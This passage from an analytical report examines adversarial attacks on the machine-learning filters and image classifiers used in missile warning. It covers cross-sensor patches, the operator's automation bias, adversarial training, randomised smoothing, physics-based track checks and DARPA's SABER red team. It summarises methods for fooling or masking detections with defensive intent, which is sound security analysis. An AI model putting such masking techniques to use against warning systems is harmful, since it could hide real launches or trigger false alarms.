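Two other studies had similar results. *Sensor Adversarial Traits* (2021) reports that changes to the image alone fooled a model that combined camera and depth data. In *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020) attacked a network that labels the parts of a scene using both visible and thermal images. The network remained vulnerable when they altered only one sensor's data.

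*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) reaches a more favourable conclusion, finding that its fused models resisted attacks on one sensor better than single-sensor models did. The findings are compatible because a fused model can be harder to fool than a single camera but easier to fool than two separate assessments that have to agree. The second comparison is the relevant one for the American warning system, which already has separate assessments.

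#### Attacks on both sensors at once

A pattern made for one kind of sensor usually has no effect on another. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) explains that an infrared camera barely registers the patterns that fool a visible-light detector, and vice versa. It attacks both with a poster that has an irregular coloured pattern and a cold patch on top. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, used the patch's shape, which both kinds of camera can record. Their program compared the two detectors' scores throughout the optimisation so that the shape didn't fool one at the expense of the other. They report success rates of about 70%.

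Research on attacking several sensors at once has gone further for self-driving cars. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021) criticises an earlier attack that changed image and lidar data independently, because there might be no real object that could produce both changes. It instead simulates a single object and calculates what each sensor would record. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes 3D-printed objects that fooled camera and lidar together, and a later study that attacked camera, lidar and radar with one object.

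These attacks use one object, which is in the same place at the same moment for every sensor, so the attacker doesn't have to match the place and time of separate signals. This is much harder with a missile. The satellite detects hot exhaust while the engines burn, and the radar detects the missile's body minutes later, so no single panel or coating would change both signals.

Making a false object appear in two sensors is harder than hiding a real one, even on a road. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, calls attacks aimed at the fusion step "relatively under-explored". It proposes one for future work, in which an infrared laser creates a false object for the camera while a second device feeds false points to the lidar. Both have to place the object in the same spot, and the target is a car only a short distance away. An attacker faking a missile would face the same alignment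 problem over thousands of kilometres.

#### An extra channel as a defence

Extra sensors can also protect a model. In *Automating Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Kalin, Noever and colleagues (2021) trained six small networks to recognise vehicles in overhead images, each using one version of the picture, such as visible light, a single colour or infrared. They then computed attacks on one network and tried them on the others. The infrared network resisted two simple one-step attacks computed on other networks, and was nearly as accurate as the visible-light network on unaltered images (73.6% against 76.4%).

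Kalin and colleagues concluded that choosing another channel would not be enough to stop the other four attacks, which refine the change over several steps, and left the remedy to future work. Their tests were digital and compared separate networks, so the results support keeping an independent infrared assessment more than they support fusing it with something else.

### Chinese research on fused recognition

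In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Alex Lewis Richter and Makena Tom, two students at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that China is moving towards fusion and away from separate confirmation. They start from a December 2025 US Defense Department assessment that China has both large warning radars and infrared satellites. China therefore has the equipment for dual phenomenology, which it lacked according to Hruby and Miller's 2021 account. Having both sensors does not mean that Chinese procedures require them to agree.

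Richter and Tom's evidence comes from Chinese technical writing. Researchers linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang designed a recognition system that fuses data from several sensors to make detection faster and more automatic. In papers from 2017 and 2018, military-affiliated researchers used AI-assisted models to combine a missile's measured characteristics into one output. Other work aims to suppress false alarms from infrared satellites by technical means. Richter and Tom found few proposals for procedural safeguards, apart from warnings against automated retaliation. One such warning, published in the Chinese military's newspaper in 2021, cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983.

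Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, whose authors worried mainly about false negatives, unlike American military analysts. This would fit a country with a smaller nuclear force that fears a surprise attack. Fusion has advantages for such a country because it can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor and keep working if a sensor fails. But Richter and Tom see a danger that officers under time pressure will act on one high-confidence answer without being able to trace it back to the separate sensors.

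Richter and Tom write in their summary that China "likely lacks dual phenomenology safeguards". In their conclusion, they are more cautious and call the matter difficult to assess with high confidence, which seems the better reading. Engineers in many countries publish papers on sensor fusion, and the Pentagon has just asked industry for a fusion engine of its own. Richter and Tom list what would change their minds, including evidence that the fused output is only advisory or that China keeps a separate algorithm for each type of sensor. Few such signs appear in the Chinese journals, but journals are a poor place to look for them because actual launch procedures would be secret.

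### What an operator can and cannot correct

Even an operator who makes no errors is a much better safeguard against triggering attacks than against masking attacks, because an operator can reject a false alarm on the screen but cannot overrule the filter on a track that the software never displays. Public accounts of the Space Force's filter differ on whether it displays the tracks it labels false.

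People make errors both by trusting incorrect system outputs and by dismissing correct ones. In 2003, the automated software of American Patriot air-defence batteries misidentified two allied jets as missiles, and the batteries shot down both, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute these accidents partly to a practice of defaulting to the automated settings. At Pearl Harbor in 1941, War on the Rocks recounts, two radar operators detected more than 50 aircraft at 137 miles, tested their equipment and reported the contact, but headquarters told them the aircraft were friendly bombers. The aircraft were Japanese, and the attack began within minutes.

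#### How often people follow wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested reliance on automated advice with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person looked at ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI then gave advice that was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer. People did so in 23% of those rounds. After AI advice, the estimated rate of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most.

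In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where everyone could check the picture against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials.

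The paper describes those percentages as covering cases in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the count for cadets seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with them. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine test conditions, there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind, close to the 516 the paper reports. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected advice, so 45% is probably far too high. The 3.9% is too low as a measure of how often wrong advice succeeds. When Kahn and colleagues considered only trials with wrong AI advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

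Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much heavier reliance in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In their first experiment, 135 people carried out a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked as enemies or civilians, and then had to recall how one of them was marked. A humanoid robot gave a randomly chosen answer. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, little better than chance. Those who kept their answers had been more confident initially.

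The difference between the two tasks probably explains much of the gap. Holbrook and colleagues gave people in the drone simulation nothing to check but their memory, while the cadets had a picture and a guide. A crew member at Buckley has a trajectory on the screen and a colleague looking at the same track, which is closer to the cadets' position. But an attacker would try to produce tracks that are hard to judge, which would put the crew closer to the position of the people in the simulation.

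The experiments also allow a rough estimate of how much it helps to display a rejected track. Suppose an attack makes the filter label a real launch as false 90% of the time.

| What the operator receives | Chance that the operator accepts the wrong label | Chance that infrared review misses the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Track with a wrong label, cadets' error rate | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Track with a wrong label, drone simulation's error rate | 58.3% | 52% |
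| No track | Does not apply | 90% |

Neither experiment used missile tracks, so the exact figures mean little. But even the more easily fooled group would catch some launches that would otherwise be missed. Operators can do this only if they receive something to review, however well trained they are.

Real crews would also work under conditions that encourage trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Falcone and colleagues imagine a sergeant at Buckley in 2028 who can't check a warning as he used to because his new software no longer lets him look at the raw data. Officers in 1979 and 1980 depended on that kind of access.

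None of these three studies covers the mistake that matters most for masking, which is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Psychologists distinguish this from acting on a machine's wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues say their design could not test for such failures to act, since people could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

If a radar later reports a missile, someone could still recover a withheld track by searching the infrared data for the launch, provided the system keeps rejected tracks and lets the crew open them. Hayes suggests that connecting the two may be the job of the "walkers" in STRATCOM's instruction, who are probably officers who move between consoles to compare information and spot discrepancies. By the time of the radar report, though, the missile in the example above would have been in flight for between six and 21 minutes.

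## Making the classifiers harder to fool, and what it costs

An operator cannot correct a filter's decision about a track that never reaches the screen, so it matters how hard the filter is to fool. Engineers can train it on altered inputs, average its answers over noisy copies of each input, or check its answers against the physics of rocket flight. These methods make some attacks harder, but they usually also make the filter show the crew more false tracks or miss some real launches. None makes a classifier immune, and on the benchmark researchers use most, the best-defended image classifiers still get about a quarter of altered images wrong.

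### Training on altered inputs

Adversarial training chooses the weights θ that keep the loss L small on the worst version of each training case that an attacker could produce within a limit ε, rather than on the case as it stands:

min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The computer first solves the inner problem by running an attack on a training case x to find the change δ that raises the loss most. Then it adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered case, keeping the correct label y. It repeats the attack for every batch, because a change that fooled the classifier before an adjustment may not fool it afterward. An attack with ten steps needs ten extra gradient calculations per adjustment, so training takes roughly 11 times as long.

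RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. The attacker knows the model's weights, may change every pixel by up to 8/255, and uses at least AutoAttack, the bundle of attacks that Mamede and colleagues ran on deepfake detectors. Wu, Song and colleagues reported the highest figures in 2025, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They measured the figures themselves, and the leaderboard does not list them.

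| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry on RobustBench, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Much of the progress since 2018 seems to have come from more data. The best RobustBench entry was trained on 300 million synthetic images. When Wu and colleagues trained a network without synthetic images, it classified 77.16% of unaltered images correctly, and 56.85% under an attack somewhat weaker than AutoAttack. With nine synthetic images for every real one, the figures rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. Real missile launches are scarce, so a track filter would probably need to be trained on simulated ones, and its robustness would depend on how realistic the simulation was.

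The best defended models in the table also had larger networks and far more data than the ordinary one, so the table probably understates how much accuracy the defence takes away. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 184 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a related design. On unaltered images, the defended models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on a collection of larger photographs, and 17.5 on a version of CIFAR with 100 categories. About half of the comparisons used a related design because Bunzel had no figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the gap for 100 categories shrinks to 14.0 points.

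No comparable figure is public for a track filter, which has only two categories and might lose less accuracy. If the loss were one percentage point, so that the filter discarded one more real launch in every hundred, it would miss an extra launch about every 20 months at five real launches a month, and nearly one a month at 80. These misses would occur even if nobody ever attacked the filter.

*ARMOR* (2026), which deals with classifiers for radar images, notes that adversarial training often requires wider or deeper networks, which also need more computation each time they run after training. This is a minor problem at a ground station but a serious one on a small satellite that sorts its own images.

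The defence also works only against the kind of change used in the inner step. Changing "every pixel by up to ε" would make no sense for a track filter, so engineers would have to replace it with the set of tracks an adversary could produce, for example by simulating missiles with shorter burns or flatter paths. A real attack may fall outside the set if it is too narrow, but if it is so wide that a launch and an aircraft can produce the same features, no classifier can tell them apart.

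### Averaging over noise

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a stronger attack may succeed where the tested one failed. Randomised smoothing does give one, of a limited kind. The computer makes many copies of an input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, classifies all the copies and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets this label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. No change to the input smaller than R can then alter the answer:

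R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual values. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then

R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

In practice the computer estimates the probabilities from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

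If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a radius of 1.16 in an image of 10,000 pixels covers a change of 0.0116 to every pixel, or about three grey levels out of 255. It also covers any change to a single pixel. But a large enough fire could turn two pixels of a satellite image from black to white, which is a change of √2, or about 1.41, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

An adversary changes heat and motion rather than pixel values, and a trivial change to the scene can cause a large change in the image. When a bright point moves over by one pixel, one pixel goes dark and another lights up, which is again a change of 1.41.

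Small targets cause a worse problem. Erasing a plume that fills one pixel changes the image by at most 1. If an image with such a plume had a certified radius of 1.16 for the label "launch", the classifier would also have to label the image "launch" with the plume erased, so the guarantee would prove that the classifier mislabels the empty image.

For a track filter, engineers could add the noise to the features instead. With 30 features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the same radius covers a shift of about 0.21 in every feature at once. A state that can choose its missile's path and burn time could probably cause a larger shift.

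Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, tested smoothing on 500 radar images of ten types of ground vehicle and compared it with their own method, which varies the viewing angle instead of adding pixel noise. A generative model redraws the vehicle as a radar would record it from other, randomly chosen angles, the classifier labels each new view, and the method takes the majority label. The table gives the share of images that the classifier labelled correctly.

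| Test | No defence | Weak noise (σ = 0.002) | Stronger noise (σ = 0.02) | Ten generated views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 90.00% | 99.45% | 20.00% | 94.72% |
| Projected gradient descent, ε = 0.005 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 20.55% | 94.18% |
| Three false reflection points on the vehicle | 30.51% | 27.64% | 16.18% | 85.63% |

Weak noise did not stop the attacks, and stronger noise left the classifier little better than guessing, which would be right 10% of the time. The rise from 90.00% to 99.45% with weak noise is strange, since noise that weak should hardly matter. It may mean the columns do not come from exactly the same classifier or images.

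The generated views did far better, even against the false reflection points, which imitate a physical attack. But the formula for R applies only to the kind of random noise described above, so this method lacks that guarantee. The attacks in the table also predate the method, and an attacker who knew about the generative model could average over many generated views. The method would not transfer easily to infrared warning, because a plume that fills a few pixels has no shape to redraw.

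### Attacks adapted to the defence

A defence can look strong only because the attacker ignored it. On RobustBench, one model scored 71.28% under the standard attacks, but 64.20% when the test also included attacks computed on the model it was built from. Another fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. A test is much more convincing if the attacker knows the defence and tries to get around it.

*Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports such a test on an infrared detector. A patch attack succeeded 86.21% of the time against the undefended detector. Retraining the detector on five altered images for each clean one cut the rate to 28.16%. A new patch computed against the retrained detector succeeded 36.89% of the time, so adversarial training kept most of its benefit, but less than the 28.16% rate implied. A different defence, which watermarks images and repairs the altered areas, reduced the attack's success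 rate only to 66.09%.

That detector looked for objects much larger than a distant plume. In *Adversarial Defense Technology for Small Infrared Targets*, Yu, Xue and colleagues (2024) used 1,367 images of targets only a few pixels in size. They trained a network to estimate the attacker's change and remove it before the image reached the detector. In one of their examples, the attack had almost erased the real target from the detector's internal features and created several false targets, so a single altered image could cause both a missed target and false alarms.

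With the cleaning step, every detector kept more than 75% of its original accuracy under attack. On unaltered images, accuracy fell by up to 7%, perhaps in part because removing small disturbances can also remove a faint target. Yu and colleagues used several standard attacks but describe none that takes the cleaning step into account, so the 75% is probably an overestimate.

*Enhancing Infrared Small Target Detection Robustness with Bi-Level Adversarial Framework* (2023) also reports better detection of small targets after training on images deliberately corrupted to make detection difficult. Corruptions such as poor contrast are useful for testing a sensor in bad conditions, but unlike a computed attack, they are not aimed at one model's weaknesses.

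### Could a rocket have made this track?

Physics offers a defence that does not depend on training examples. A rocket accelerates by throwing exhaust backwards, so its engine gives it an acceleration of

a = vₑ · q / m

where vₑ is the speed of the exhaust, q is the mass of fuel burned per second, and m is the missile's remaining mass. Gravity and air resistance then reduce the acceleration. Take a missile whose exhaust leaves at 2.6 km a second and which burns 1% of its launch mass every second. Its engine provides 26 metres per second squared at launch and 52 after 50 seconds, when half the mass is gone. A ground fire does not accelerate at all, and an aircraft with its afterburner on soon settles at a steady speed.

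Brightness has to fit as well. A faster burn generally makes a brighter plume, although the type of fuel and the altitude also matter. Software can try every plausible combination of exhaust speed, burn rate and mass, predict the track for each, and compare it with the measurements:

χ² = Σ (measured − predicted)² / s²

Here s is the sensor's typical measurement error. If χ² is large even for the best combination, probably no ordinary rocket made the track.

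The Space Force's filter already uses speed and altitude. But it learns from what C4ISRNET calls real-world data, which covers past missile flights and not every way a missile could fly.

If the software deletes every track that fails the check, the check creates a new way to miss a launch, because a missile that manoeuvres or drops a stage at an unexpected moment may fit none of the modelled rockets. It would be safer to display every track that a rocket could have made, whatever label the learned filter gives it. To mask a launch, an attacker would then have to make a real rocket fly in a way that fails the check.

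This safer design brings back some false tracks. Most of them would probably be short and faint, since a few imprecise detections fit almost any rocket. The check also does nothing against a forger who launches a real rocket.

*Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) builds a looser physical rule into training. The brightness of cars and people in thermal images changes with the weather and time of day, but the same one of the two is brighter in most images. The method puts more weight on stable relations like this. For one detector on one collection of street scenes, it improved robustness by an average of 9.0% over the next-best method. An attacker can still reverse the order of two classes by adding enough heat to overcome the usual gap in brightness between them, for example with a fire.

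### Twice as many tracks for a more cautious filter

The simplest defence is to let the filter discard fewer tracks. By Sodders's figures, a filter that removed 60% of false tracks instead of 80% would leave about 2,600 tracks a month instead of 1,300, or one every 17 minutes instead of every 33.

The benefit depends on how the filter scores tracks, which is not public, but an invented example shows the pattern. Suppose the scores of false tracks follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the filter discards every track that scores below a threshold. The threshold must be 0.84 to remove 80% of false tracks and 0.25 to remove 60%.

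| Normal score of the launch | Reduction needed to hide it, 80% filter | Reduction needed to hide it, 60% filter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (clear launch) | 3.16 | 3.75 |
| 1 (borderline launch) | 0.16 | 0.75 |

For a clear launch, a cautious setting doubles the crew's work and makes the attacker's task only 19% harder. For a borderline launch, such as a small missile with a short burn, the attacker needs almost five times the reduction. The cautious setting therefore makes more sense for regional warning, where such missiles are common, than for warning of large missiles, which the filter would recognise easily.

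The cautious filter is also easier to fool with a forged track. One that scores like a typical false track would reach the operator 40% of the time instead of 20%.

### What zero misses can show

In the published study of more than 100,000 tracks, the filter discarded no real event. If a filter misses a proportion p of real launches, the chance that it misses none out of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

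p ≈ 3 / n

If the study matched the operational ratio of 1,200 false alarms per real event, about 83 of the 100,000 tracks were real, and the limit is 3/83, or about 3.6%. The actual mix is not public, and the developers may well have added real launches from older records. With 1,000 real launches, the limit would be 0.3%.

At 6,500 tracks a month, 100,000 tracks are about 15 months of traffic. If the study used the same mix of tracks as operational traffic, its result is compatible with as many as 2.3 missed launches a year. This figure holds whichever count of real launches is right, because a higher count would mean more launches in the test and more launches to miss in service.

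Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires 3,000 real launches without a miss. That would take 50 years at five launches a month, or just over three years at 80.

Even these limits hold only if the launches were independent and typical of future ones. The roughly 120 ballistic missiles that Iran fired in one night in April 2024 were probably of only a few types, so they would count for much less than 120 separate tests. The zero would also be weaker evidence if the developers had chosen the filter's threshold using the same tracks, since they could have picked one that kept every real event. Sodders does not say how they chose it.

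The study included no adversary, so the 3/n rule gives no limit on misses under attack. Ordinary testing measures how often errors occur on the inputs that happen to arise, but an adversary searches for inputs that cause errors. The undefended model on RobustBench classified 94.78% of ordinary images correctly and none of those altered to fool it.

Testing a detector in bad weather does not show how well it will resist an attack either. Mei and colleagues ranked object detectors on aerial images with various kinds of random noise and with fog, rain and snow, and YOLOv5 came first or second every time. Under four patch attacks, a different detector came first for each, and YOLOv5 was outside the top five for two of them.

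### Red teams for military AI

Militaries use red teams, groups that play the adversary, to find weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, may be the largest public red-teaming effort on adversarial attacks. DARPA says researchers usually test such attacks in simulations or well-controlled settings, and that the operational risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". SABER's programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says DARPA wants to learn how an adversary could combine different kinds of attack, which nobody has fully explored.

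The red team will combine physical objects, computed attacks, hacking and electronic warfare. DARPA (2025) set out to test the hypothesis that a team with these tools can assess a system more effectively than a team without them. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team will receive different amounts of information about the target, so the results should show how much secrecy protects a model. The team will also have to consider effects on several sensors. The vehicles involved include a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras.

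In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for the defence company BAE Systems. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, describes a four-stage programme of about two years, with three quarters of that time spent building the team and its tools and carrying out assessments. Much of the work is therefore probably still under way.

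ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* gives the scope of the programme, SABER, as autonomous air and ground systems that could enter service within one to three years. That scope does not include missile warning. Some of SABER's methods would not carry over to it, because a red team can drive a vehicle past a printed patch many times a day but cannot repeatedly launch missiles in view of a satellite.

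To test a track filter, the team could use recorded and simulated tracks and, with full access to the model, look for the smallest departure from normal flight that makes the filter discard a real launch. If only an impractical flight path fools the filter, it is fairly safe from masking. But if a slightly shorter burn is enough, commanders should know that before they let the software remove tracks from the screen.
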